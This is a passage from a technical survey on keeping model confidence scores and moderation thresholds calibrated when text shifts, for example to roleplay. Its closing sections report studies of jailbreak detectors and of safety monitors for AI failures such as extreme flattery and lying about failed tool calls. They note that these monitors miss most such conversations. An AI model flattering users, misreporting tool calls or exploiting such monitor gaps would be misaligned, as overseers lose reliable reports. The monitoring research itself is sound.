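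Refitting did not restore the ranking that Pinocchio lost on unseen domains. The paper also shows that a low ECE can mean little when the ranking is poor. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of language models' stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.009, far below the 0.107 of Pinocchio's uncalibrated scores on the same answers. But the calibrated confidence had a Brier score of 0.231, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, while Pinocchio's was 0.164. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a labelled sample from the new domain before choosing a repair. If the ranking is still good, refitting the calibrator is enough. If the ranking has also got worse, they recommend fine-tuning the model that produces the scores.

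The number of labels needed for fine-tuning varies widely. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measured how many labels a newly trained classifier needs to beat Jev, the commercial typed-decision model, on macro F1. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a mid-sized text classifier, needed between 100 and 250 labels for hate speech, but did not clearly beat Jev at sorting requests into 150 kinds even with 14,939. Adapting an open language model with 4 billion parameters took at most 100 labels for hate speech and financial sentiment.

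A retrained model also needs a new calibrator, fitted on labels the model was not trained on. With 2,500 labels for the 150 kinds of request, DeBERTa was right 82% of the time, but its average confidence was 32%.

### When groups need different corrections

A single refitted calibrator can fail if the target text contains groups with different errors. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* covers such a case, using the open-weight typed-decision model Laya and 1,065 questions about support tickets, hardware faults, sentiment and similar topics. It fits a separate temperature for each group of questions with the same type and number of options. To avoid testing on the fitting data, it splits the questions into five parts and calibrates each part with temperatures fitted on the other four.

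| Group | Questions | Confidence minus accuracy | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among 3–5 options | 681 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Choice among 12 options | 270 | +0.22 | 4.20 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Rating | 89 | +0.08 | 1.03 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −0.12 | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.068 |

Before calibration, the pooled ECE was only 0.073 because overconfidence on 12-option questions partly cancelled underconfidence on questions with three to five options. The mean of the four group errors was 0.143. Using a single temperature of 2.43 for all questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173 and the mean group error to 0.210. That temperature was too low for the 12-option questions, and it lowered confidence on the largest group, where confidence was already too low.

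This temperature improved log loss slightly, from 0.694 to 0.660, but worsened the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219. The many confident mistakes in the 12-option group weigh heavily in log loss and probably raised the shared temperature.

Fitting one temperature per group reduced the pooled ECE to 0.039 and the mean group error to 0.073. About 60% of the improvement in the group mean came from the 12-option questions. Another 31% came from the yes-or-no questions, but there were only 25 of these, and a perfectly calibrated model could easily have shown the same original error by chance. The lower mean is therefore much stronger evidence of a repair for the 12-option questions than for the other groups.

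Part of the conflict between groups came from an earlier calibrator. Laya divides its logits by a stored temperature for each group, 1.76 for three to five options and 0.5 for 12. Multiplying the stored and fitted temperatures gives 1.33 and 2.10, so the raw logits of both groups needed softening. The fitted temperature of 4.20 for 12 options is uncertain because the tutorial used rounded probabilities and had to replace zeros with small numbers. Other reasonable replacements gave temperatures as low as 2.25. A team should record the raw logits and remove any existing calibrator before fitting a new one, or it may mistake the old one's errors for differences between kinds of text.

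The tutorial also tested transfer by fitting the group temperatures on six of its seven datasets and applying them to the seventh, for each dataset in turn. The mean group error fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random splits. The ECE rose on two of the seven datasets. The repair lowered the mean group error for 31 of 33 versions of the model with random splits, but for only 21 with a whole dataset left out.

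Even these results may overstate performance on real conversations. A language model wrote every question to fit a chosen label, then labelled it again without seeing that label, and the authors dropped the questions on which the two labels differed. Accuracy here therefore measures agreement with that model. Dropping those questions also removed ambiguous text, which is likely to be common in roleplay.

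For roleplay, useful groups might be first and later turns, or replies given as an assistant and as a character. The software has to know each case's group when it applies the calibrator. Groups that are easy to define may not match the cause of the error. Among Laya's questions with three to five options, confidence was 0.22 too low in Japanese and 0.15 too high in Arabic. Some of that difference is noise, because there were only about 27 questions per language.

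### What to fit with 10, 50, 100 or several hundred labels

The number of labels limits how many numbers a team can fit reliably. If a model is right in a share p of cases, its accuracy measured on n independent labels has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The table uses p = 0.7. The recommendations combine this calculation with the test results, and they are rough guides.

| Independent target labels | Standard error of accuracy | What to fit |
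|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | One number, kept close to the source calibrator |
| 50 | 0.06 | One temperature or offset, or Platt scaling with a penalty |
| 100 | 0.05 | Platt scaling |
| 400 | 0.02 | Platt scaling for each group with at least 40 labels, or isotonic regression if it does better on held-out conversations |

If seven of ten labeled answers are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A team with ten labels can therefore correct a gross error but can't check the result. It can fit a temperature if the model is overconfident throughout, or an offset if a filter's positives have become rarer. When Afrin and Shihab tested language-model judges, 16 target labels improved the average score but still left some transfers worse than with no calibration.

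The Laya tutorial supports starting with temperature scaling. With ten labels per group, its mean group error was already 0.089, and 320 labels lowered it only to 0.078. Platt scaling had a lower error from about 40 labels per group and reached 0.046 with 320. Isotonic regression needed about 80 labels per group to achieve most of its benefit. On the 25 yes-or-no questions, isotonic regression always returned a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which software would treat as certainty.

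Platt scaling can also go badly wrong on a small group if a few scores separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In one group, the tutorial's fitted slope ran to nearly 80,000 until the authors limited how far each fitting step could move. A penalty that keeps the fit near a sensible starting point also prevents this. The team minimises

total log loss + λ · [(a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)²],

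where a₀ and b₀ are the slope and offset of the source calibrator. With few labels, the penalty keeps the new calibrator close to the old one. The log loss grows with every label, so the target data gradually take over. If the source calibrator does worse on the target than the raw scores, a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 0 make a better starting point, because they leave the scores unchanged.

These numbers apply when both outcomes are common. If 5% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 100 labeled messages will contain about five harmful ones, and the estimated rate could easily be 3% or 7%. For a rare outcome, the number of positive labels matters more than the total number of labels.

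### Which conversations to label

If outcomes within a conversation correlate at 0.5, then by the earlier formula, labelling ten turns from each of ten conversations gives the equivalent of about 18 independent labels, while labelling one turn from each of 100 conversations gives 100. Annotators have to read the context even to label one turn, so labelling three turns per conversation may be a good compromise. At the same correlation, 100 conversations then give the equivalent of 150 independent labels.

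The simplest sound way to choose messages for labeling is to take a random sample of recent conversations, spread across users and characters. When harm is rare, a random sample contains few positives, so a team may want to include more messages with high scores. This doesn't bias the positive rate at any given score, because a calibrator conditions on the score. It can still distort a temperature or Platt fit, which will be most accurate at the scores with the most labels.

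Choosing messages that users have reported is riskier. Among messages with the same score, reported ones are more likely to be harmful. Suppose a service has 10,000 messages, 100 of them reported. Moderators label all the reported messages and find 60 harmful, then label 100 of the 9,900 others and find 2 harmful. Simply combining the labels gives a harm rate of 62/200, or 31%. Each unreported label represents 99 messages, however, so the estimate for the whole service is

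(60 + 99 · 2) / 10,000 = 2.6%.

A calibrator fitted on these labels needs the same weights, 1 for reported messages and 99 for the others. If moderators label only reported messages, no weights can correct the sample, because it contains no information about unreported ones. Most of the estimate comes from the two harmful messages in the unreported sample, so the team should label more unreported messages before relying on it.

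### Borrowing a temperature from several other domains

A team with no roleplay labels can fit one temperature across the labelled text it does have, such as exam questions, support chats and moderation logs, giving each domain equal weight so that the largest doesn't dominate. It should also fit a temperature on each domain separately. If these run from 1.3 to 1.6, a value near 1.5 is a reasonable guess for roleplay, but if they run from 0.7 to 4, no single value is safe. Leaving out each domain in turn, as the Laya tutorial did with its datasets, shows how often a temperature fitted on the other domains makes calibration worse on the one left out.

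Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) use this approach in *Releasing the Inner Jev*. They turn open language models into typed-decision models and fit one temperature for each type of question, using kinds of task that the models were not trained on. They keep every temperature at 1 or above, so calibration never raises confidence. For Gemma 4 31B, which they did not train further, the fitted temperatures were 6.0 for choices and 7.2 for yes-or-no questions. At 7.2, a probability of 0.999 becomes 0.72. On 2,352 test questions, scaling raised the model's overall score from 72.9 to 79.6. That score averages accuracy and calibration, and a temperature doesn't change the preferred answer, so the whole gain came from calibration.

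Their released software moves every yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is closer, which would spoil a later calibration test. For example, a correct probability of 0.51 becomes 0.801. A new calibrator can't recover the original values from this output, so it needs the probabilities from before they were moved.

Two methods from 2024 predict a temperature from the text instead of using the same one everywhere. The first is Thermometer, by Shen and colleagues. It trains a small network ψ on several labelled tasks. For each prompt x, the language model produces a vector of internal features φ(x), which the network turns into a positive number. The temperature for task k is the average over its N prompts:

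T_k = (1/N) · Σₙ ψ(φ(xₙ)).

Training divides the model's logits by the task's temperature, T_k, computes the log loss on the task's labels and adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all tasks. A penalty favours temperatures near 1. For a new task, the language model processes the unlabelled prompts, and the temperature is the average of the network's outputs for them. If three prompts give 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the temperature is 2.

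Shen and colleagues report that their method calibrates better than competing methods on new tasks and adds only about 0.5% to the running time. A network trained for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model also improved calibration for the 70-billion-parameter version. They describe the method as a step towards a universal calibrator for new tasks that are similar to the training tasks, but roleplay might not be similar enough. The network also uses no labels from the new task, so two sites that apply different rules to the same messages would get the same temperature.

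Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per dataset worked better than one per prompt. But if a service mixes ordinary chat with roleplay, a temperature averaged over both may suit neither. The team should sort the conversations first, then predict a temperature for each kind.

The other method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling, predicts a temperature for every token. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a small network that takes the language model's last hidden states as input and outputs a number τ for the next token. The method multiplies all the logits for that token by e^τ, which is equivalent to using a temperature of e^(−τ). This can lower the model's confidence in a name or date without lowering its confidence in the grammar around it.

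They trained the network on general instructions with replies written by GPT-4. When the language model's top token matches the reply, the loss is the ordinary log loss with weight 1 − α. When it doesn't, the target becomes an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, with weight α. If the top token is right with probability p and the network could choose any distribution, this loss would be lowest when the top token's probability is approximately

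(1 − α)p / [(1 − α)p + α(1 − p)].

With α = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, this equals p. With α = 0.6, a token that is right half the time would get a confidence of only 0.4, so a larger α leads to underconfidence.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on exam questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each cell gives the ECE with one fixed temperature, then with adaptive temperatures.

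| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.270 → 0.125 | 0.187 → 0.069 | 0.492 → 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.175 → 0.092 | 0.065 → 0.061 | 0.443 → 0.192 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.093 → 0.050 | 0.269 → 0.254 | 0.313 → 0.165 |

The adaptive version had the lower ECE in all nine comparisons, even though its training text was largely unrelated to the tests. On TriviaQA, however, adaptive temperatures left the 13-billion-parameter model's Brier score at 0.200, the same as without calibration, while the fixed temperature lowered it to 0.185.

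Much of the gain came from the new loss. On MMLU, the smaller Llama model had an ECE of 0.270 with a fixed temperature, 0.226 with adaptive temperatures trained with ordinary log loss, and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures trained with the new loss. The fixed temperature was also fitted with ordinary log loss, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to each token. All the models were overconfident on these tests, and a method that mainly lowers confidence could do worse on a model that is underconfident when playing a character.

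In later tests of other calibrators that read hidden states, MTCal transferred to new questions in conversations of the same form, but Tran's frozen probe became much less accurate after a user objected. Reading hidden states helps only if they relate to correctness in the same way in both domains.

### Reweighting labelled source text to resemble the target

Unlabelled roleplay shows which texts are common in the target domain. If the probability of each outcome given the full text is the same in both domains, a team can refit the calibrator on the source cases, giving more weight to those that resemble roleplay. The earlier theorem uses the weights w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x), which a domain classifier can estimate.

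The team mixes n_source source texts with n_target target texts and trains a classifier to return d(x), the probability that a text comes from the target. By Bayes' rule,

d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = (n_target / n_source) · w(x),

so the weight is

w(x) = [d(x) / (1 − d(x))] · (n_source / n_target).

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of source and roleplay texts, a source text that it gives a 75% chance of being roleplay gets a weight of 3, and one that it gives a 25% chance gets a weight of 1/3. The classifier's probabilities have to be calibrated, and the team should compute them for texts that the classifier was not trained on.

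Large weights reduce the amount of usable data. The effective number of source cases is approximately

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the earlier example, 750 of the 1,000 source cases are questions with a weight of 1/3 and 250 are banter with a weight of 3, so the effective number of cases is 429. If ten cases instead had a weight of 99 and the other 990 had a weight of 0.01, the effective number would be about 10, and the calibrator would depend almost entirely on ten labels.

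The effective number can be high even when the weighting has failed. If the classifier separates the domains perfectly, all source cases can get nearly equal weights, as happened in Afrin and Shihab's tests. The team should also check the classifier's AUROC. A value near 1 means that the source contains little or nothing resembling the target. After weighting, the source should match the target in average score, reply length and other measurable features.

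When whole texts are too different to reweight, the team can weight by a few broad features, such as whether a reply makes a factual claim or is banter. This requires the stronger assumption that cases with the same score and features have the same chance of being positive in both domains. The team can test this with even a small labelled target sample. If factual claims with a score near 0.8 are right 85% of the time in the source but 60% in roleplay, the assumption fails and reweighting won't repair the calibrator.

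### Correcting for changed class frequencies

If only the frequency of each outcome has changed, unlabelled target scores can reveal the new frequency. The usual method is expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between correcting the probabilities and estimating the frequencies. Let π(y) be the frequency of outcome y in the source and q(y) the current estimate for the target. EM starts with q = π and repeats two steps:

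1. Multiply each probability P(y | x) by q(y) / π(y), then rescale the probabilities for that text to sum to 1.
2. Replace q(y) with the average corrected probability of y over all target texts.

Suppose a filter gives every message a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated on a source with 50% harmful messages. It gives 0.8 to 80% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones. In a target domain with 10% harmful messages, 26% of all messages then score 0.8. EM starts with an estimated harm rate of 50%, and the next three estimates are 36%, 27% and 22%. The estimates settle at 10%. At that rate, a score of 0.8 is corrected to 0.31, the same value as in the earlier calculation with a known rate.

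EM can give badly wrong probabilities if the harmful or harmless messages themselves change too. Suppose harm is again at 10% in a roleplay, but villains' lines cause 40% of the harmless messages to score 0.8. Then 44% of all messages score 0.8 (0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.4). Because EM assumes that only the harm rate has changed, it estimates that rate at 40%. It corrects 0.8 to 0.73, but only 0.08 / 0.44, or 18%, of these messages are harmful.

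With only two scores, EM can match the target's score distribution perfectly in both examples, so the unlabelled data can't show whether the assumption is false. With more scores, the team can combine the source's score distributions for harmful and harmless messages in the estimated proportions. If the result doesn't match the target's distribution, the assumption is false. A match supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. A better check is to label some target messages and compare the scores of the harmless ones with those of harmless source messages.

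Iqbal and colleagues tested EM on typed-decision models with five public datasets. For each dataset, they created 50 target sets by resampling test cases in different class proportions. The text within each class therefore stayed the same, which is the most favourable situation for EM.

Nobody trained these models on the task, so they have no known class frequencies to use as π. Iqbal and colleagues instead used the model's average prediction on unlabelled source text. With this starting point, EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets on which Jev was worst calibrated. They found no significant change on the other three datasets.

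Starting EM from the true source frequencies made calibration worse. In a further test on financial sentiment, Jev's average ECE was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with EM from its average prediction and 0.172 with EM from the true frequencies. Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the source sentences were neutral. When EM starts from the true frequencies, it corrects for this bias as if it were a change in class frequencies. Starting from Jev's average prediction largely avoids this error.

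Adding labelled source data helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech, EM alone lowered Jev's average ECE from 0.271 to 0.254. Fitting a temperature and an offset for each class on labelled source cases, then applying EM, lowered it to 0.071. Most of Jev's error did not come from the change in frequencies, since its ECE on the original hate-speech data was already 0.279. A team with labelled source cases should correct that error before applying EM.

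EM also can't repair a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by any correction leaves it at zero. Jev gave the right option a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Iqbal and colleagues also compared Jev with a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier under these shifts. On the 50 target sets for financial sentiment, Jev's ECE rose by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's. Over 2,000 sets, the average difference was 0.4 points, so much of the 1.7-point difference came from which 50 sets they had drawn. A test with a few simulated changes in harm rate could mislead a moderation team in the same way.

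Label-shift correction failed between different tasks in Afrin and Shihab's tests. EM therefore makes most sense for adapting a roleplay calibrator from one period or user group to another on the same service, where the characters and rules stay the same but the share of harmful messages changes.

### From available data to method

| Available data | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred target labels | Platt scaling for each group, or isotonic regression if it does better | Brier score and ECE for each group on held-out conversations |
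| About 100 target labels | One Platt fit | Signed gap between confidence and accuracy in the largest groups |
| 10 to 50 target labels | One temperature or offset, kept near the source calibrator | Whether the correction has the right direction; more labels before relying on it |
| Target labels that show poor ranking | Retrain or replace the scoring model, then calibrate it on separate labels | AUROC, and Brier score against a constant base rate |
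| Labels from several other domains | One temperature across domains, or a predicted temperature | Harm rate when each domain is left out in turn |
| Labelled source text and unlabelled target text that overlap | Importance weighting with a domain classifier | Classifier's AUROC, effective number of cases, and a few target labels at the same scores |
| Labelled source text and unlabelled target text with only new class frequencies | Source calibration followed by EM | Match between predicted and actual score distributions, and scores of labelled harmless cases |
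| Unlabelled target text and no labels from any domain | EM from the model's average prediction on source text, if only class frequencies changed | Labels from the target as soon as possible, since EM leaves most existing error in place |
| Labels from one source domain and no target text | No reliable repair | Collect and label target conversations first |

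## How to use calibrated probabilities once the text changes

Software uses a probability to decide whether to act on an answer, decline to give one, flag a message or pass the case to a person. A calibrator that transfers badly to new text does harm only when it changes one of these decisions, and how often that happens depends on the decision threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a model's answer is right. Acting on a wrong answer costs C_error, and having a person review the case costs C_review. The expected cost of acting without a review is (1 − p) · C_error, so acting is cheaper when

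p > 1 − C_review / C_error.

If the loss from an error is ten times the loss from a review, the threshold is 0.9. Brom and Weigang prove that for a calibrated model, no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected loss. The same formula gives the threshold for abstaining when the loss from giving no answer replaces the loss from a review.

For a filter, p is the probability that a message is harmful. Flagging a harmless message costs C_alarm and letting a harmful one through costs C_miss, so flagging is cheaper when

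p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

If a missed message costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the filter should flag everything above 0.05.

Suppose a team fits a calibrator on exam questions and uses it on 1,000 roleplay replies. The team considers one error as bad as doing ten reviews. These figures are invented.

| Replies | Probability from the exam calibrator | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
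| 400 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The first two groups pass the threshold of 0.9, so the software acts on 700 replies and sends 300 to a person. The calibrator implies 36 errors among the 700, but there are 80. If each error counts as 10 reviews, the total is 80 · 10 + 300 = 1,100 reviews, which is more than the 1,000 needed to check every reply. With a calibrator refitted on roleplay, only the first group would pass. A person would check 600 replies and the software would act on 20 wrong ones, for a total of 800. A calibrator fitted on harder text could instead give probabilities that are too low. If it gave the first group 0.85 and the others less, a person would have to check all 1,000 replies.

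The exam calibrator is also wrong about the first group, giving 0.97 instead of 0.95, but this doesn't change the decision because both values are above the threshold. A team should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold it uses.

Brom and Weigang measured such costs for the multilingual version of Laya, the open-weight typed-decision model, on short requests in Portuguese. When an error counted as much as ten reviews, the cost with raw probabilities was 0.99 reviews per request, almost the same as the 1 review per request of sending everything to a person. A temperature fitted on other requests of the same kind lowered this to 0.79. When an error counted as much as 100 reviews, scaling lowered the cost from 3.04 to 1.28, which was still worse than reviewing everything.

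### Calibration and false-alarm rates

Many safety filters use a threshold with a different purpose. The team picks the score that only 1% or 5% of harmless messages exceed, which fixes the false-positive rate,

P(S ≥ t | Y = 0).

The false positive rate depends only on how harmless messages score, while calibration depends on the share of harmful messages at each score. A filter can therefore keep its false positive rate and lose its calibration, or the reverse. One example is a filter that gives every message a score of 0.2 or 0.8 and flags those that score 0.8.

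| Domain | Messages scoring 0.8 | Harmful at 0.8 | Harmful at 0.2 | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Harm becomes rarer | 26% | 31% | 3% | 20% |
| High scores become more common | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The second row is the earlier example of label shift, in which the share of harmful messages falls from 50% to 10%. The false-positive rate stays at 20%, although the score of 0.8 is now far too high. In the third row, both scores are still perfectly calibrated, yet the filter flags half of all harmless messages. A team that needs both a probability and a limit on false alarms has to test calibration and the false-positive rate separately.

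### False-alarm thresholds on real conversations

Even the share of text that a threshold flags can change a lot between kinds of text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use a probe to find places where a language model may be reciting its training data. They set the threshold so that the probe fired at 10% of token positions in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. It fired at 10.1% of positions in other Pile text, 12.7% in chat instructions, 5.7% in school mathematics problems and 3.8% in answers full of numbers. These shares are not false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled which positions were memorised.

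In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms from five detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) on four chat models. They set each detector's threshold using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5%. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had typed.

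One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, another collection from real users, the false-alarm rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. When they set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat instead, it flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of the other harmless prompts there.

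ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one also gave lower rates, so a larger calibration set doesn't explain the improvement. MTK improved partly because it already used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which gave other Dolly prompts unusually low scores. A roleplay filter could have the same problem if its developers used tidy, curated text both for its harmless training examples and to set its threshold.

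### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose thresholds with a mathematical guarantee, and they work even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The basic version returns a set of options, C(X), that contains the right one with a chosen probability:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

An option's score is 1 minus its probability. With 99 labelled cases, the limit for a 90% guarantee is the 90th smallest score among their correct options. The set for a new case contains every option that scores no higher than this limit. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct option.

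The argument works only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Roleplay cases are not exchangeable with exam questions. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a change in the mix of texts can break it, as it can break a calibrator. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of factual questions and 75% of banter, coverage falls from 90% to 80% when banter rises from one quarter of the cases to three quarters.

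In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) correct for a change in the text by reweighting the calibration cases with a domain classifier. They prove that coverage then holds if the classifier is good enough and the new text is a mixture of the calibration domains, so calibrating only on exam questions and news gives no guarantee for roleplay.

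Related methods guarantee the accuracy of the answers that software acts on. For each candidate threshold, they compute a cautious lower estimate of accuracy above it and accept the threshold only if that estimate reaches the target. A 95% target needs at least 59 labelled cases above the threshold, all of them correct. If the true accuracy were only 95%, the probability of n correct answers in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. By the same calculation, a 90% target needs at least 29 cases and a 99% target at least 299.

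If a team chooses the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy reaches the target, the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. In Brom and Weigang's tests, thresholds chosen this way missed the target for more than 5% of calibration samples in 147 of 190 evaluations. Thresholds chosen by a more cautious method, Learn then Test, did so in none.

Those evaluations treated calibration cases and new cases as exchangeable. Brom and Weigang checked six thresholds on further requests from the same dataset, and Learn then Test failed for two. In one, the accuracy of a fine-tuned Laya had fallen by only one point, from 97.5% to 96.5%, and a 99% guarantee failed for 30% of the calibration samples.

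### How accuracy thresholds transfer

Brom and Weigang also tested whether a threshold chosen in one language works in others. They used English requests to choose a threshold at which Jev, the commercial typed-decision model, would be right in at least 95% of the cases it decided alone. When they applied it to the same requests in 51 other language versions, Jev met the target in only eight. Its ECE was no higher than 0.030 in any of the 51.

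The threshold failed despite good calibration because it was very low. In English, Jev could decide more than 99% of requests alone with an accuracy of 96.2%, only 1.2 points above the 95% target. Jev missed the target in every language where accuracy fell by that much or more. If the probabilities had been exactly calibrated, a threshold of 0.95 would have met the target in every language, because each accepted case would have had at least a 95% chance of being right. It would also have sent more cases to a person. When a team expects the mix of text to change, it is therefore safer to set the threshold on the probability of each case than on average accuracy.

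Calibration did not hold when the task changed. Jev's ECE was 0.020 on Portuguese requests, 0.076 on news headlines and 0.171 on financial tweets. Ordinary typing errors also made Jev miss its 95% target in 9 of 12 tests, although they lowered its accuracy by only about one or two points. These errors matter for roleplay because people rarely type it as neatly as benchmark text.

A change in difficulty can have the same effect within a single exam. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds meant to keep the error rate on answered science questions below 10%. The calibration questions were split evenly among easy, medium and hard. When half of the test questions were hard, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% of trials when the mix stayed the same.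 Part of this increase comes from defining "hard" by the model's own confidence, since the figure was 31% when another model's confidence was used instead. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level nearly eliminated the problem for Qwen.

They also applied thresholds set on one exam, MMLU-Pro, to another, ARC-Challenge. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 29% of the ARC questions, compared with 70% when they set the threshold on ARC itself. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the transferred thresholds accepted no questions. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a larger shift in these models' scores. But both models were wrong on more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so no useful threshold met the 10% limit there. A threshold transferred to TriviaQA from a different trivia dataset also accepted nothing. That result is little evidence about transfer, because thresholds fitted on 500 TriviaQA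 labels accepted nothing either.

Labels from the target exam solved the problem for Llama. It could answer no questions with 25 labels, because at least 29 are needed. It answered 28% of questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

### A monitoring routine

No threshold or calibrator stays right just because it was right when the team tested it, so a service needs a routine:

1. For every case, log the raw score, the calibrated probability, the decision, the domain and the turn number, along with the versions of the model, prompt and calibrator. Without the raw score, the team can't refit.
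2. Every week or month, label a random sample from each domain, with no more than one turn per conversation.
3. For each domain, compute the mean calibrated probability minus the share of positives, with its standard error. If the threshold has a target false-positive rate, measure that as well.
4. Compare each domain's score distribution, and the share of cases it sends to people, with those from the calibration period.
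5. Repeat the checks before any change to the model, prompt or moderation rules goes live.

The random sample must include cases that the software decided without a reviewer, because the cases it sends to reviewers have low confidence and are a poor guide to the rest. Brom and Weigang therefore labelled a random 5% of the accepted cases in their monitoring tests.

Problems take longer to detect with small samples. In those tests, labelling 5% of cases gave about 25 labels for every 500 cases. A system that retrained the model when these labels showed a problem typically first retrained it 1,900 to 2,800 cases after a harmful change. If a sample of roleplay replies has a mean probability of 0.80 but only 71% of them are right, the gap is good evidence of overconfidence with 200 labels but could easily be chance with 50.

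Choosing a new threshold regularly can help more than occasional retraining. Brom and Weigang simulated two harmful changes: new kinds of request, and swapped meanings for some labels. With a fixed model and threshold, accuracy among accepted cases was below the 95% target in 94% of the 500-case periods after the first change and 96% after the second. Setting a new threshold in every period with Learn then Test reduced these figures to 37% and 21%, but required 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 cases, most of which came from sending more cases to people. That even the best automatic method missed the target this often is a reason to have a person decide whether the model should stay in use.

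Monitoring the scores requires no labels and can reveal a sudden influx of new text. Only new labels can reveal a conditional shift, in which the same text should get a different label, for example because a site has tightened its rules on fictional violence.

### After a model update

Updating the model can change scores even if the users and their conversations stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes that flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the underlying language model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

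AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these tests, so a team that checked only the ranking would not have noticed the change. For example, if harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the ranking unchanged but puts 15% of harmless prompts above the old threshold.

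The remedy takes little work if the team has kept a set of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested a check that estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of these prompts' scores after the update. Across a larger set of tests covering many layers of the models, the check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and it passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. A general test for any change in the score distribution also caught most of these cases, but it passed only 54% of the others.

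Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of the study's first phase. Checking whether the filter still catches harmful messages, and whether its probabilities are still right, requires labelled harmful cases as well. For a roleplay service, the stored prompts should also include harmless roleplay, because the Dolly thresholds failed on real users.

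Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with an ordinary prompt, then kept it when they switched to a prompt that asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step. The error rate among answered questions rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36% of questions instead of 67%. They also recommend setting a new threshold whenever a developer compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision.

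### Detecting unfamiliar text

Another precaution is to detect text unlike the calibration data and send it to a person. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested this for safety monitoring in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). They trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of unsafe behaviour absent from that set, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls.

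Adding two measures of unfamiliarity to the guard's score raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught from 38.8% to 45.7%, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The measures were perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability, and Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a conversation's internal activations lie from those of familiar safe conversations, allowing for how much the activations normally vary. None of the methods caught more than 2% of the conversations that contained insecure code, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a text is familiar.

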